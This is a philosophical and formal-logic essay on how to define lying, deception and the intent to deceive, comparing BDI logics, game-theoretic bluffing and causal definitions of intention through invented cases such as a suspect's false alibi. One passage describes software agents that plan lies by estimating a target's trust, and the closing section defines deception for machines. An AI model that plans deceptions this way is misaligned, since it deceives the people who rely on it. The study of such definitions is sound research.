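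This matches Bratman's view that people can rationally intend what they doubt will happen, but not what they believe won't. Rao and Georgeff (1991) set out to formalise this view, known as the asymmetry thesis, in *Asymmetry Thesis and Side-Effect Problems in Linear-Time and Branching-Time Intention Logics*. da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi attribute to Rao and Georgeff a similar pair of principles for goals, which says that a rational agent's goals must be consistent with its beliefs, but that it can have a goal without the matching belief. Adding the consistency bridge and leaving out the belief bridge gives us both halves of the thesis. However, if we make Bratman's rationality requirement an axiom, the logic cannot represent someone who irrationally intends what they are sure won't happen.

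Those who accept the belief bridge have to describe Anna differently, perhaps as only trying to deceive Ben. A logic can also have an operator for trying. Sakama and colleagues report that Firozabadi and colleagues, who study fraud, write H_a q for "*a* attempts to bring about *q*", whether or not the attempt succeeds. The formula B_a ¬p ∧ H_a B_b p would then be true of Anna even if she had no intention to deceive.

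### Before and after the lie

The belief bridge seems to make lying with an objective impossible. The definition of such a lie includes both I_a B_b q and ¬B_a B_b q, but under the belief bridge the first implies B_a B_b q, which contradicts the second.

It would be unfair to use ¬B_a B_b q as a quick argument against the expectation condition. Sakama and colleagues include the formula because there is no reason to lie to someone who already believes *q*. The expectation condition concerns what the hearer will believe *afterwards*. Sakama and colleagues' language cannot express this difference because they chose not to model how communication changes the hearer's beliefs.

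The same limitation affects their definition of withholding information with an objective. Suppose the seller keeps quiet about the leak so that the buyer will believe *q*, that the roof is sound. The definition requires both ¬B_a B_b q and B_a (¬B_b r → B_b q). The second formula means the seller believes that if the buyer does not believe the roof leaks, she believes it is sound. If the seller is also sure that the buyer does not believe it leaks, B_a B_b q follows, which contradicts the first formula. The definition therefore fits only a seller who thinks the buyer may already believe the roof leaks.

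We can avoid the confusion by combining the intention operator with van Ditmarsch's lying announcements. For a speaker who believes *p* false and lies that *p*, the two bridges become

I_a B_b p → B_a [¡a p] B_b p

and

I_a B_b p → ¬B_a [¡a p] ¬B_b p.

The first formula means that a speaker who intends to be believed expects to be, and the second means that such a speaker does not expect to be disbelieved. The belief-based proposal and its weaker variant each equated the intention with one of these conditions. Here each condition is only necessary for the intention, so the host who fears that his guest will take the joke seriously does not count as intending to deceive.

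### Believing that success is an option

Rao and Georgeff (1991) offer another way to connect intention with belief in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (BDI stands for belief, desire and intention). Like Sakama and colleagues, they treat intention as a basic attitude, not definable in terms of beliefs and desires, but their logic also represents time. Each possible situation belongs to a tree with a single past and a branching future. The branches represent choices the agent or others could make, and an agent who is unsure of the facts considers several trees possible.

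In this logic, an agent who intends to bring something about must believe that it is an *option*, meaning that every tree compatible with the agent's beliefs has at least one branch that leads to it. The agent must therefore believe that success is achievable, but need not believe that events will follow such a branch.

This works for Anna if she is sure that Ben could accept her story and wonders only whether he will, because every tree has a branch on which he believes her. But it gives the wrong result for Anne in the number puzzle. Her beliefs are compatible with a tree in which Bill has 1 and another in which he has 3. If he has 3 and is sceptical, there is no branch on which he believes that she knows his number, so Anne does not believe that success is an option and cannot intend it. The consistency bridge lets her intend it, because she thinks that Bill may have 1. Rao and Georgeff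 themselves say in their paper on the asymmetry thesis that this logic captures only a weak form of the thesis.

### Intending every logical truth

Treating intention like belief has strange results. In both logics, people intend every logical truth and everything that follows logically from what they intend. Sakama and colleagues prove that, in their logic, everyone is always sincerely communicating every logical truth to everyone else and intending them to believe it. Nobody can communicate a contradiction, so the logic cannot describe a suspect who has overlooked a contradiction in her alibi, which is the kind of mistake a detective like Ben would look for.

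Other results are odd but harmless. If Anna intends Ben to believe that she was at home, she also intends him to believe that she was either at home or at the warehouse. But in this logic, Ben cannot believe the first without also believing the second. The rule also covers only what follows *logically* from her intention, not everything she thinks will result from it.

The rule does more damage when we combine separate intentions. Take the fraudster, *f*, who writes to two business partners, telling one of them *s* and the other *t*, and is sure that they will not both believe him. Suppose we say that he intends to deceive each of them:

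1. I_f B_1 s and I_f B_2 t are both true.
2. Intentions include what follows logically from them together, so I_f (B_1 s ∧ B_2 t) is true.
3. By the consistency bridge, he does not believe that B_1 s ∧ B_2 t is false.
4. But he does believe this.

This is Bratman's reason for denying that the fraudster has both intentions, and it also applies to the million letters. Someone who thinks a fraudster can intend each of these deceptions must reject either the consistency bridge or the rule that combines intentions.

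Rao and Georgeff mention that one could remove the combining rule by using "minimal models", which the logician Brian Chellas developed. In these models, roughly, each situation comes with a list of the propositions a person intends. The list can include "Partner 1 believes *s*" and "Partner 2 believes *t*" without including their conjunction, so the fraudster can have both intentions and still satisfy the consistency bridge. Rao and Georgeff say that this only partly solves the general problem, and they keep the ordinary rules. In minimal models, someone who intends a proposition still intends every logically equivalent one. Some plausible inferences also become harder to justify, such as Sakama and colleagues' result that someone who tells two lies together is lying about their conjunction.

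Fowler and colleagues include a symbol for intending in their calculus and specify which inferences people may draw with it, without using possible situations at all. An agent need not intend every logical truth, because no rule allows that inference. The calculus treats intending as intending to perform an action at some time. This suits Anna's intention to tell Ben a story, but is less natural for her intention that he believe it.

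### Naming intention without explaining it

A more philosophical objection is that the operator names intention without explaining what it is. The formula I_a p is true if *p* holds in every situation compatible with *a*'s intentions, but we need to know what *a* intends before we can say which situations those are. Sakama and colleagues quote a complaint by Arkoudas and Bringsjord that knowledge, belief, desire and intention are all formally analysed in the same way, in terms of possible situations.

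If we read I_a as "*a* hopes that", the rules for intention and its links with belief fit about as well as before, provided that people's hopes are consistent and they know what they hope for. The logic therefore does little to explain the difference between hoping to deceive Ben and intending to, which Harman used belief to explain. This does not conflict with the stated aim of Sakama and colleagues, which is to formalize existing philosophical definitions, not to offer new philosophical insights.

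B_a has the same limitation. A model specifies which situations are compatible with Anna's beliefs without explaining what it is to believe something, and logicians still find it useful. The limitation matters more for intention, because Harman and Bratman disagree about what intention is, while nobody in this debate is asking what belief is.

A better reply is that a logician can add rules for what intentions do. In Rao and Georgeff's logic, if an agent intends to perform a simple action now, it performs that action, successfully or not. This is not true of hoping. They also describe three ways an agent might keep an intention over time. A *blindly committed* agent keeps it until it believes it has succeeded. A *single-minded* agent also gives it up if it stops believing that success is possible, and an *open-minded* agent gives it up when the result is no longer one of its goals.

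These rules give a more plausible account of the traveller whose chances with the ticket inspector rise and fall as they talk. If he is single-minded and never stops believing that he could persuade the inspector, his intention stays the same. The rules give the intention symbol some content that a symbol for hoping would lack, though they don't prove that this is the right account of intention.

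### O'Neill's definition of deception

Even with an operator for intending, it is easy to define deception badly. Sakama and colleagues discuss a definition by O'Neill, on which *a* deceives *b* about *p* if

I_a B_b p ∧ B_a ¬p ∧ B_b p.

On O'Neill's definition, *a* deceives *b* about *p* if *a* intends *b* to believe *p*, *a* believes *p* is false, and *b* does believe *p*. The definition does not mention any action by *a*. Suppose Anna posts Ben a letter in which she lies that she was at home, but the letter gets lost. Meanwhile, Ben misreads a neighbour's statement and concludes that she was at home. By this definition Anna has deceived him, although nothing she did affected what he believes. Sakama and colleagues call this result "rather odd".

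They suggest using a causal connective, ⇒, so that *a* deceives *b* by lying if

(C_ab p ∧ B_a ¬p ∧ I_a B_b p) ⇒ B_b p.

This means that *a*'s lie *brings about* *b*'s belief. It gives the right result for the lost letter, but like O'Neill's definition, it does not require *p* to be false. It would therefore count Sartre's prisoner as having deceived his interrogators about his comrade's hiding place, even though they ended up with a true belief. To exclude him, we have to add ¬p.

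With this addition, if Ben believes Anna because of her story, she has deceived him, even though she thought she had only a one in ten chance of succeeding. The belief bridge would imply that she did not intend Ben to believe her, so on this definition she would have neither lied to him nor deceived him by lying.

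## Intention built from goals and preferences

A logician can try to define intention from other attitudes instead of taking it as a basic symbol. In the best-known attempt, *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), Cohen and Levesque define intention in terms of beliefs, goals and time. Roughly, a person intends a result if they have chosen it and are committed to it. Such a definition could explain intention instead of just naming it. It also keeps the logic smaller. Creel (2005), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, counts this as a practical advantage for people who build software agents, because every basic operator adds complications.

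### Persistent goals

In Cohen and Levesque's logic, a possible future is a single line of events. Write G_a q for "*q* is true in every future that *a* has chosen", and F q for "*q* is false now but will be true later". Anna has a *persistent goal* that *q* if she meets three conditions:

1. G_a F q. In every future she has chosen, *q* comes true.
2. B_a ¬q. She believes that *q* is not true yet.
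3. She will not give up the first condition until she believes either that *q* is true or that it never will be.

Let *q* be B_b p, "Ben believes that Anna was at home". The conditions fit Anna, who has settled on getting Ben to believe her, knows that he doesn't yet, and will keep adding details until he is convinced or she decides that he never will be. The suspect who only wants something on the record fails the first condition, because the futures he has chosen include some in which Ben doesn't believe him.

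The second condition also handles a case that the belief-based formula got wrong, in which Anna repeats her alibi to Ben, who already believes it. She cannot have the goal of bringing about what she thinks is already true. But people also lie to maintain a false belief. If Ben starts to doubt the alibi, Anna may lie again to stop him from changing his mind. To describe this, we have to include a time in the goal. "It is midnight and Ben believes that Anna was at home" is false until midnight, so Anna can have it as a persistent goal even while Ben believes her.

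The third condition is stricter than most people's commitments. Suppose another suspect confesses and Ben tells Anna she can go. She no longer cares whether he believes her alibi, even though he doesn't yet believe it and still could. Cohen and Levesque allow for this by letting people hold a goal relative to other beliefs and goals, so Anna can drop hers once her reason for it is gone. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (2020) objects that they do not analyse what these other reasons for dropping a goal might be.

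### How much expectation a goal requires

Cohen and Levesque require goals to be compatible with beliefs. A person must have chosen at least one future, and their beliefs must leave open every future they have chosen. So if *q* comes true in every future Anna has chosen, it comes true in at least one future she thinks possible, and she cannot believe that *q* will never be true.

This is only the weakest strength of expectation, and Anna meets it. Her beliefs also allow futures in which Ben laughs at her story, but she has not chosen those futures. Sabrina, the physicist who thinks her proof is impossible, could not have the goal of completing it.

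A persistent goal is not yet an intention. Anna might have a persistent goal that the neighbour withdraw the statement to the police, without planning to do anything about it. Cohen and Levesque therefore define intending a result as a more complex persistent goal. As Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007) explain, the person must be committed to doing something that brings the result about, *and to believing just beforehand that they are about to bring it about*.

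This extra clause excludes people who get what they want by accident, but it also brings back a strong expectation of success. When Anna tells her story, she does not believe that she is about to convince Ben. So even if he believes her, she has not done what the definition says she was committed to doing. And if she knows in advance that she will never feel confident, she confidently succeeds in none of the futures she thinks possible. In that case, the theory lets her have the goal of deceiving Ben but not the intention.

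This seems to be a flaw in the definition. If Anna gambles that Ben will believe her, and he does because her story is consistent, her success is not an accident. She got what she wanted in the way she meant to.

### Singh's criticisms

In 1992 the computer scientist Munindar Singh raised three problems for the theory. Creel and colleagues summarise these problems and try to solve them. One is closely related to Anna's lack of confidence. The definition of intending an action also requires a person to believe, just beforehand, that the whole action is about to happen. Someone with two intentions would therefore have to know in advance how to fit the steps together. Anna may intend both to tell her story and to find out what the neighbour said, but she can't plan the order of her remarks, because it depends on what Ben asks.

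The theory also wrongly implies that nobody can intend to do the same thing twice in a row. Suppose Anna has just told her story, and knows it, when Ben says "Tell me again". A persistent goal must be something she believes is not yet true, so she cannot have the persistent goal of having just told it. Creel and colleagues reply that people intend actions for the sake of some outcome, and that the outcomes differ. A lumberjack who swings an axe twice wants a deeper cut the second time. Anna might tell her story once so that Ben will believe it and again so that he will see that it hasn't changed. This reply brings the theory closer to the idea of an aim, since her intention now includes the outcome she is trying to bring about.

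Singh's remaining criticism concerns a theorem that certain persistent goals always come true. Applied to Anna, the reasoning is as follows:

1. Anna has a persistent goal that Ben believe her.
2. Nobody keeps a goal forever, so she will drop it at some point.
3. She will drop it only if she believes that he believes her, or that he never will.
4. Suppose that she never comes to believe that he never will, and that she is always right when she thinks that he believes her.
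5. Then, at some point, Ben believes her.

The argument is valid, but its assumptions guarantee that Anna succeeds even if she says nothing.

To prevent this, Creel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of intention. A person *weakly* intends a result if they are committed to having done something that brings it about. They *strongly* intend it if they also believe that what they are about to do will bring it about. Anna intends to deceive Ben only weakly, because she thinks success is possible, as weak intention requires, but isn't sure of it. The distinction lets us agree with both Harman and Bratman, provided they are talking about different states.

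Creel and colleagues add an assumption to rule out endless procrastination. A person must at some point strongly intend a goal, unless they come to think it impossible before dropping it. But this also rules out lucky gambles. Suppose Anna tells her story without much hope, Ben believes it, and she drops the goal because she has achieved it. She never thought success impossible, and she never had a plan she was sure would work. The assumption implies that this cannot happen, although it is what liars like Anna hope for.

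### Side effects of a chosen future

Requiring goals to be compatible with beliefs has the awkward consequence that agents also "choose" side effects they may not want. If Anna has chosen only futures that her beliefs leave open, anything she is sure will happen happens in all of them. Suppose she thinks that if Ben believes her, he will conclude that the neighbour lied. Ben believes her in every future she has chosen, so he also concludes in each of them that the neighbour lied. Anna has therefore "chosen" this result too, even though she may have nothing against the neighbour.

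Most theorists agree that someone who expects a side effect of her action need not intend it. Wooldridge, Parsons and colleagues (2017) use the standard example of someone who intends to go to the dentist and believes it will hurt, but does not intend the pain.

Cohen and Levesque use commitment to separate the two. Halfway through the interview, Anna might realise that the neighbour could have seen somebody else driving her car, so Ben could believe her without thinking that the neighbour lied. She would then stop planning on the neighbour's disgrace, even though it had not happened and was still possible, but she would keep trying to convince Ben. His believing her is therefore a persistent goal, while his blaming the neighbour is not.

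This works only if the thought does occur to her, because the third condition for a persistent goal is about what actually happens later. If Anna goes on thinking the two results are inseparable, and both come about, she has kept both goals until she believed she had achieved them. Ben's blaming the neighbour then meets all three conditions, although she never acted to bring it about. A better test is whether she *would* drop that goal if she thought she could convince Ben without his blaming the neighbour.

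Creel and colleagues concede that some of the side-effect problem remains in both the original theory and their own. Later logicians have tried other solutions. Da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi extend Bratman's asymmetry thesis using possibility theory, which represents degrees of uncertainty, and report that their version avoids the problem. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) argues that a person can intend one result without intending another that they believe to be equivalent to it. If Anna is sure that Ben will believe her if and only if he blames the neighbour, the two results occur in exactly the same futures that she thinks possible, so a definition based only on which of these futures contain a result cannot distinguish them. The paper therefore develops a logic in which intending one does not imply intending the other.

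According to *Intention as Commitment toward Time*, none of the later logics of belief, desire and intention adopted Cohen and Levesque's definition. They took intention as basic instead, as Rao and Georgeff did.

### Adding preferences

The preference relation that van Ditmarsch and colleagues suggested in 2012 looks simpler, since it just picks out the situations that an agent prefers. In a 2010 version of the same chapter, they explain how to add the intent to mislead to the conditions for a lie, by requiring that the victims believe the false statement in the speaker's most preferred situations. The 2010 version leaves out the formal details.

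This does not avoid an intention operator, because any such relation defines one. Write Pref_a q for "*q* is true in every situation that *a* most prefers". With this symbol, Anna's lie meets the condition

B_a ¬p ∧ Pref_a B_b p.

The symbol works just like I_a. We add it to the language, rather than only keeping the relation in the model, because the conditions for an action in this logic are themselves formulas. The intent to mislead can be one of those conditions only if the language can express it.

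The two operators could still follow different rules. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues think it reasonable for preference to follow the usual rules for belief. These would include Pref_a q → Pref_a Pref_a q, meaning that people prefer to have the preferences they have, which is doubtful for someone ashamed of wanting to deceive a friend. Because the preference relation is independent of the belief relation, nothing guarantees that people know what they prefer, whereas the bridge axioms of Sakama and colleagues guarantee that people know what they intend.

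Calling the relation "preference" also creates a problem, because in the situation that Anna most prefers, there was no burglary and Ben has never heard of her. He has no beliefs there about where she was, so Pref_a B_b p is false, and she does not count as intending to deceive him. We can fix this by considering only the situations that she thinks could result from her speaking. Among these, she prefers the ones in which Ben believes her. But these preferred situations are very like Cohen and Levesque's chosen futures, and they raise the same problem with side effects. If she is sure that Ben cannot believe her without blaming the neighbour, he blames the neighbour in all of them.

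A person can also prefer a result without acting in order to get it. Suppose a gang orders a witness to give a false alibi in court and threatens to hurt her if she refuses. She gives it only because of the threat, but she prefers that the jury believe it because the trial would then end sooner. Since she also believes the alibi is false, she meets the condition for intending to deceive. Anna meets it too, but unlike the witness, she would have no reason to tell her story if it had no chance of convincing Ben.

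### Planning a lie

A model of planning can connect what a speaker wants with what the speaker does. *Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems* (Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues, 2019) describes one in which a software agent called Donald answers questions from another called Ivan. For each possible answer, Donald works out what Ivan would conclude if he believed it, and looks for one that would lead Ivan to the false conclusion Donald wants. He then estimates his chance of success by multiplying his estimate of Ivan's trust in him, given his skill at reading that trust, by his confidence in his own picture of Ivan's mind.

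Whether Donald goes ahead depends on his character. A "reckless" Donald tries to deceive if the estimate is at least 0.25, and a "cautious" one only if it is at least 0.75. If the two numbers are 0.6 and 0.5, the estimate is 0.3, so only the reckless Donald lies.

The reckless Donald thinks he will probably fail to deceive Ivan, but he still intends to under Sarkadi and colleagues' definition. They define deception as an intention to make someone believe a falsehood for the sake of some further goal, and treat success separately. In their model, Donald's estimate of his chances helps determine whether he acts on his intention, but is not part of the intention itself.

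The fixed thresholds are less convincing, because the chance of success that makes a lie worth telling depends on what the speaker could gain and lose. With his threshold, even the reckless Donald would have kept quiet in the place of the traveller without a ticket, although a 5% chance of success was enough to make lying worthwhile for that traveller.

Isaac and Bridewell (2014) make the further goal central to their account in *Mindreading Deception in Dialog*. They want artificial agents to recognise deceptive speakers, and they think philosophers' disputes about the intent to deceive hinder this. They look instead for an *ulterior motive*, a goal that the speaker ranks above the norm of saying only what one believes. On their account, a lie is a statement that contradicts the speaker's beliefs and comes with such a motive.

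In one example, a patient asks an emergency doctor for the painkiller Vicodin, complaining of a severe headache. If he wants the drug so he can sell it, he has an ulterior motive, even if his head really hurts. The doctor needs to know whether the patient has an unstated agenda, but not necessarily what it is.

An ulterior motive requires no particular expectation of success. Anna has one, since she cares more about going home than about telling the truth, but so does the suspect who gives a false alibi only to have something on the record. Isaac and Bridewell can count both as liars, which may be enough for lie detection, but the ulterior motive does not show which of them is trying to make Ben believe something. To show that, their framework has to give Anna a specific goal about what Ben believes. The framework has a separate place for each agent's goals, so it too treats a goal-like attitude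 as basic.

### Lying, deceiving and bluffing in games

Game theorists try to do without such an attitude by starting from payoffs and forecasts. In the games that Sobel studies, a sender knows some fact and sends a message to a receiver, who then makes a decision. Some messages have an accepted meaning, and such a message is a *lie* if that meaning is false given what the sender knows. The sender doesn't need to forecast the receiver's reaction or have any aim, so the host who jokes that the soup is poisoned is lying by this definition. To defend leaving intention out, Sobel cites an experiment in which Coleman and Kay asked people to judge eight stories. Their judgements depended most on whether the speaker believed the statement was false, but also on whether it was false and whether the speaker intended to deceive.

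*Deception* does require a forecast. Roughly, a message is deceptive if the sender could have sent another one that would have left the receiver with more accurate beliefs. More exactly, let μ(· | m) be the probabilities that the sender thinks the receiver will assign after message *m*. Then *m* is deceptive if there is another message *n*, which leaves the receiver thinking the truth at least possible, such that

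μ(· | m) = k μ(· | n) + (1 − k) ρ,

where *k* is at least 0 but less than 1, and ρ gives the truth no probability at all. The beliefs after *m* are thus a mixture of the beliefs after *n* and completely mistaken ones.

One of Sobel's examples has two states and two messages. We can turn it into a story about used cars, with invented numbers. Half the cars are sound. Sellers of sound cars always say "sound", and sellers of faulty cars say "sound" half the time and otherwise admit the fault. A buyer who knows this and hears "sound" should think that the car is sound with probability

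0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 2/3.

If the car is faulty, "sound" is a lie. It is also deceptive, because it leaves the buyer giving the truth a probability of only 1/3, whereas "faulty" would have made him certain of it. (Here *k* is 1/3.) The forecast of 1/3 affects only whether the message is deceptive, and what the seller wanted affects neither that nor whether it is a lie.

The forecast need not be that the receiver will probably believe the message. Sobel suggests averaging the receiver's possible beliefs when the sender can't be sure which message will get through, and we can treat Anna's doubts about Ben in the same way. Suppose that Ben is 80% sure she was out. She thinks there is one chance in ten that her story will convince him completely, and that otherwise he will stay at 80%. On average, he will then give the truth a probability of

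0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.72.

This is less accurate than the 0.8 he would have if she said nothing, and the same would be true for any chance of success above zero. So her story is deceptive even though she expects it to fail.

But if a confession would make Ben certain of the truth, silence is deceptive as well, because it leaves him with less accurate beliefs. Sobel describes deception informally as a deliberate attempt to induce incorrect beliefs, but the formal definition includes people who make no such attempt, like a suspect who says nothing on a lawyer's advice.

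Sobel's definition of a *bluff* comes closer to capturing an aim, because it takes the sender's payoffs into account. A deceptive act is a bluff if the sender would have done better with a different act had the receiver known the truth. The traveller's lie fits this definition. If the inspector knew that nobody had stolen the ticket, the traveller would gain nothing by lying and would lose 2 from embarrassment. Now suppose that lying doesn't embarrass him. If the inspector knew the truth, lying and keeping quiet would be equally good, so the lie is no longer a bluff, even though he tells it for the same purpose. Sobel proves that there are no bluffs in equilibrium when messages don't themselves affect payoffs. Whether a deceptive act is a bluff therefore depends on whether pretending itself lowers the sender's payoff, not on whether the sender is trying to deceive.

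Perhaps we could read the aim directly from the sender's choice, by checking whether deceiving the receiver pays. Sobel discusses a game by Ettinger and Jehiel that shows why this is difficult. Two players, Row and Column, choose at the same time, and Column loses whatever Row wins:

| Row wins | Column chooses left | Column chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| Row chooses up | 5 | 3 |
| Row chooses down | 0 | 7 |

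They play twice. Half of all Row players are "coarse" and choose up both times. The rest are rational, and choose up in the first round and down in the second. Column knows that rational players choose up half the time, but not that they always do so in the first round. With a rational Row, the game goes as follows:

1. In the first round, Row chooses up, Column chooses left, and Row wins 5.
2. Column now thinks that Row is coarse with probability 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25) = 2/3. This is a mistake, because both kinds of player open with up and the probability is still 1/2.
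3. Column therefore expects Row to choose up again with probability 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6. Choosing left would lose about 4.17 on average and choosing right about 3.67, so Column chooses right.
4. Row chooses down and wins 7, for a total of 12.

If Row had opened with down, she would have won nothing in the first round. Column would then have known she was rational and would have chosen left in the second round, where Row could have won 5 by choosing up. Opening with up therefore earns Row 7 more in total, and she can foresee that it will mislead Column. Sobel classes this opening as both deceptive and a bluff.

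Up is the better choice in the first round taken by itself, where it wins her 5 and down wins nothing, so she would open with up even if Column paid no attention to it. Her choice therefore doesn't show that she is trying to mislead Column. If up won her less than down in the first round, nothing in the game except its effect on Column could explain why she chose it.

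## Intention read from what the speaker would otherwise have done

A single choice may not show what a person is trying to do, as Row's opening move did not show whether she was trying to mislead Column. Asking what the person would have chosen in other circumstances can help. If Anna had known that Ben would come to believe she was at home whatever she said, she would have had no reason to tell him her story. The suspect who only wants something on the record would still have told a story in that situation.

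Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) turn this thought into a definition in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. Roughly, an agent intends to cause a result with an action if another action would have been just as good for the agent had it been certain to cause the same result. In their example, Alice waters her plants but wouldn't bother if they were going to grow anyway, so she intends them to grow. The definition needs no basic symbol for intending, and it doesn't mention how likely Alice thinks the plants are to grow. It refines a definition from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. We can apply that earlier definition directly to Anna.

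### A causal model of the alibi

A causal model is a set of variables with equations that show how each one depends on the others. Some variables get their values from outside the model. Anna's alibi needs four variables, each of which is 1 for yes or 0 for no:

- *S*: Anna tells her story.
- *R*: Ben is receptive. This comes from outside the model, and Anna thinks it has a 10% chance of being 1.
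- *B*: Ben believes that Anna was at home.
- *H*: Anna goes home tonight.

The equations are B = S × R and H = B. So Ben believes the story if Anna tells it and he is receptive, and he lets her go if he believes it.

To find out what would have happened if Ben had believed her anyway, we replace the equation for *B* with a fixed value and keep the other equations unchanged. Anna then goes home even if she says nothing.

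Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add probabilities for the situations a person thinks possible, and a payoff for each way things could turn out. They assume that people choose the action with the highest expected payoff. Let going home be worth 100 to Anna, and let telling the story cost her 2 in embarrassment. (These numbers are invented.)

### Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition

Write E(x) for the expected payoff of doing *x*. Write E(y; W_x) for the expected payoff of doing *y* instead while the variables in the set *W* keep the values that *x* would have given them. A person *intends to affect* the variables *V* by doing *x*, compared with some set of alternatives, if there is a set *W* that includes *V* and meets two conditions:

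1. E(x) ≤ E(y; W_x) for at least one alternative *y*. Once the variables in *W* are settled, the person has no need to do *x*.
2. E(x) > E(y; W′_x) for every alternative *y* and every smaller set W′ inside *W*. Nothing in *W* is there unnecessarily.

The person *intends to bring about* a particular value *v* of *V* if two more conditions hold:

3. After *x*, the probability that *V* has the value *v* is above zero.
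4. No other value that *V* might have after *x* has a higher expected payoff.

The last two conditions are meant for cases like a surgeon performing a risky operation on a patient with lung cancer. The surgeon intends to affect whether the patient lives, but if the patient dies, the surgeon did not intend that outcome.

For Anna, the only alternative we will consider is saying nothing:

1. Telling the story is worth 0.1 × 100 − 2 = 8.
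2. Saying nothing is worth 0.
3. If she says nothing but Ben's belief is whatever her story would have made it, she can expect 0.1 × 100 = 10. This is more than 8, so the first condition holds with *B* as the only variable in *W*.
4. The only smaller set is the empty one, which fixes nothing. Since 8 is more than 0, the second condition holds.
5. Ben has a 10% chance of believing her, so the third condition holds.
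6. She goes home if he believes her and not otherwise, so his believing her is the better outcome. The fourth condition holds.

Anna therefore intends Ben to believe her story. We can do the same calculation for two speakers who caused trouble for other definitions. Suppose the other suspect gains 5 and loses 2 by having a statement on the record. Suppose the host gets 5 in enjoyment from his joke about the soup, but would lose 50 if his guest took it seriously, which he thinks has a 2% chance of happening.

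| Speaker | Speaks | Says nothing | Says nothing, with the hearer's belief as speaking would have made it | Intends the belief? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 8 | 0 | 10 | Yes |
| Suspect who wants a record | 3 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Host | 4 | 0 | −1 | No |

This definition separates the host from Anne in the number puzzle, as long as Anne has something to gain if Bill thinks her number is 0. No requirement about the strength of expectation could do that. The definition also gives the right answer for the witness whom a gang forces to lie in court. She would keep quiet if she weren't threatened, so avoiding harm is enough to explain her lie without appealing to what the jury believes.

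### Possible or likely?

The third condition requires only that success be possible, but the second requires that telling the story be worth more than saying nothing. Anna's payoffs match those of the traveller without a ticket, so her chance of success must be above 2%. If going home were worth 1,000 to her, a chance above 0.2% would be enough.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner have doubts about this result. They think the definition fits the ordinary word "intends" when an action's effects are certain or nearly certain, but that otherwise we often say "hopes". They find it strange to say that someone who buys a lottery ticket intends to win $5,000,000, or that a doctor intends to cure a patient with an operation that has a 30% chance of success. This is Harman's distinction again, but they do not build it into the definition. The doctor is a weaker example than the lottery player, because the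 doctor's skill helps determine what happens.

Lawyers have a practical reason not to require that an intended result be likely. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, notes that in law a person can directly intend an unlikely result just as much as a nearly certain one. In Ashton's example, a plane owner plants a bomb for the insurance money, and in one version the bomb has only a 1.5% chance of going off. It would be odd if the owner could avoid a charge of intending the explosion by choosing a less reliable bomb. Ward and colleagues adopt the same principle, so in their account an agent can intend any result that it thinks has a chance above zero.

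The fourth condition causes a different problem. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that Ben will believe Anna, apologise and drive her home. If *B* has a separate value for this outcome, that value is the best one, so the condition implies that Anna intends only this outcome. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that we might count all reasonably good outcomes instead.

Ward and colleagues replace the condition by asking in which *settings* an agent intentionally causes a result. A setting fixes everything that comes from outside the model. Anna intentionally causes Ben's belief in the setting where he is receptive. So if he does believe her, she has deceived him on purpose, even though she thought she had only one chance in ten. The traditional definition of deceiving seemed to require this result.

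Ward and colleagues count only the settings in a smallest set that explains the agent's choice, to leave out settings where a result comes about by chance. This can leave out too much. Suppose that Ben might believe Anna for any of three reasons: the neighbour was vague (5%), he thinks the neighbour has a grudge (4%), or he has watched the television programme she describes (1%). Telling the story is still worth 8. If Ben's belief were certain in just the first two settings, silence would be worth 9, which is enough to explain her choice, so the third setting is in no smallest set. By this definition, if Ben believes her because of the programme, she has not intentionally caused his belief, although she prepared that detail to convince him. If telling the story did not embarrass her, silence would have to be worth 10, and the third setting would count. It is hard to see why her embarrassment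 should affect whether she caused his belief intentionally.

### Two reasons and two routes

So far, Anna has had only one reason to speak, and Ben could come to believe her story in only one way. If either changes, the simple test of whether she would have acted differently fails.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine that Louis plants a bomb at a table where Rufus and Sibella will have lunch. He gains 50 from each death. If Rufus were certain to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and vice versa, so by the simple test he intends to kill neither. The definition therefore lets *W* include more than the variable we are asking about. Louis would have no reason to plant the bomb only if both deaths were certain anyway, so he intends both. Row also gains from her opening move in two ways, and by the fuller definition she does intend to affect Column's second choice.

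Now suppose that Ben is sure to believe the alibi, and that if Anna keeps quiet, her brother will give it for her. Keeping her brother out of it is worth 10 to her.

- If she tells the story, she gets 100 − 2 = 98.
- If she says nothing, she gets 100 − 10 = 90.
- If she says nothing and only Ben's belief is fixed, her brother still speaks, so she still gets 90.
- If she says nothing and only her brother's silence is fixed, nobody gives the alibi and she gets 0.
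- If she says nothing and both are fixed, she gets 100.

Silence is as good as speaking only if both outcomes are fixed. She therefore intends Ben to believe that she was at home and also intends to keep her brother out of it, which seems right.

Ward and colleagues also allow for several results at once, and their definition leads to the same verdict. But they state as a corollary that agents never intentionally cause what would have happened whatever they did. Ben would have believed the alibi whatever Anna did, so the corollary fails in this case, and the definition looks more plausible.

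The approach does worse if Anna is indifferent. Suppose she minds neither telling the story nor involving her brother, so both options are worth 100. She tells the story herself, choosing her details as carefully as before. Speaking is no longer better than saying nothing, so the second condition fails, and the approach implies that she does not intend Ben to believe her. But people can do something for a reason even when they had an equally good alternative.

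Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner could reply that we should compare Anna's lie with a confession, which her brother could not undo. On that comparison, she does intend to deceive. They let the modeller choose the alternatives, and their own examples show that this choice affects which results count as intended. A man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. Compared with not working, he intends both results. Compared with another job at the same pay that would please his parents, he intends only to impress his girlfriend. This may be harmless when we are explaining why he took one job and not the other, but it is more awkward if whether Anna lied depends on the alternative we choose.

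### Defining belief by behaviour too

An observer usually can't observe a person's probabilities and payoffs directly, and it may be unclear whether a machine has any. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, therefore define both belief and intention by what an agent does and what it would do in other circumstances. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it knew the proposition was true, and would have acted differently if it had known the proposition was false.

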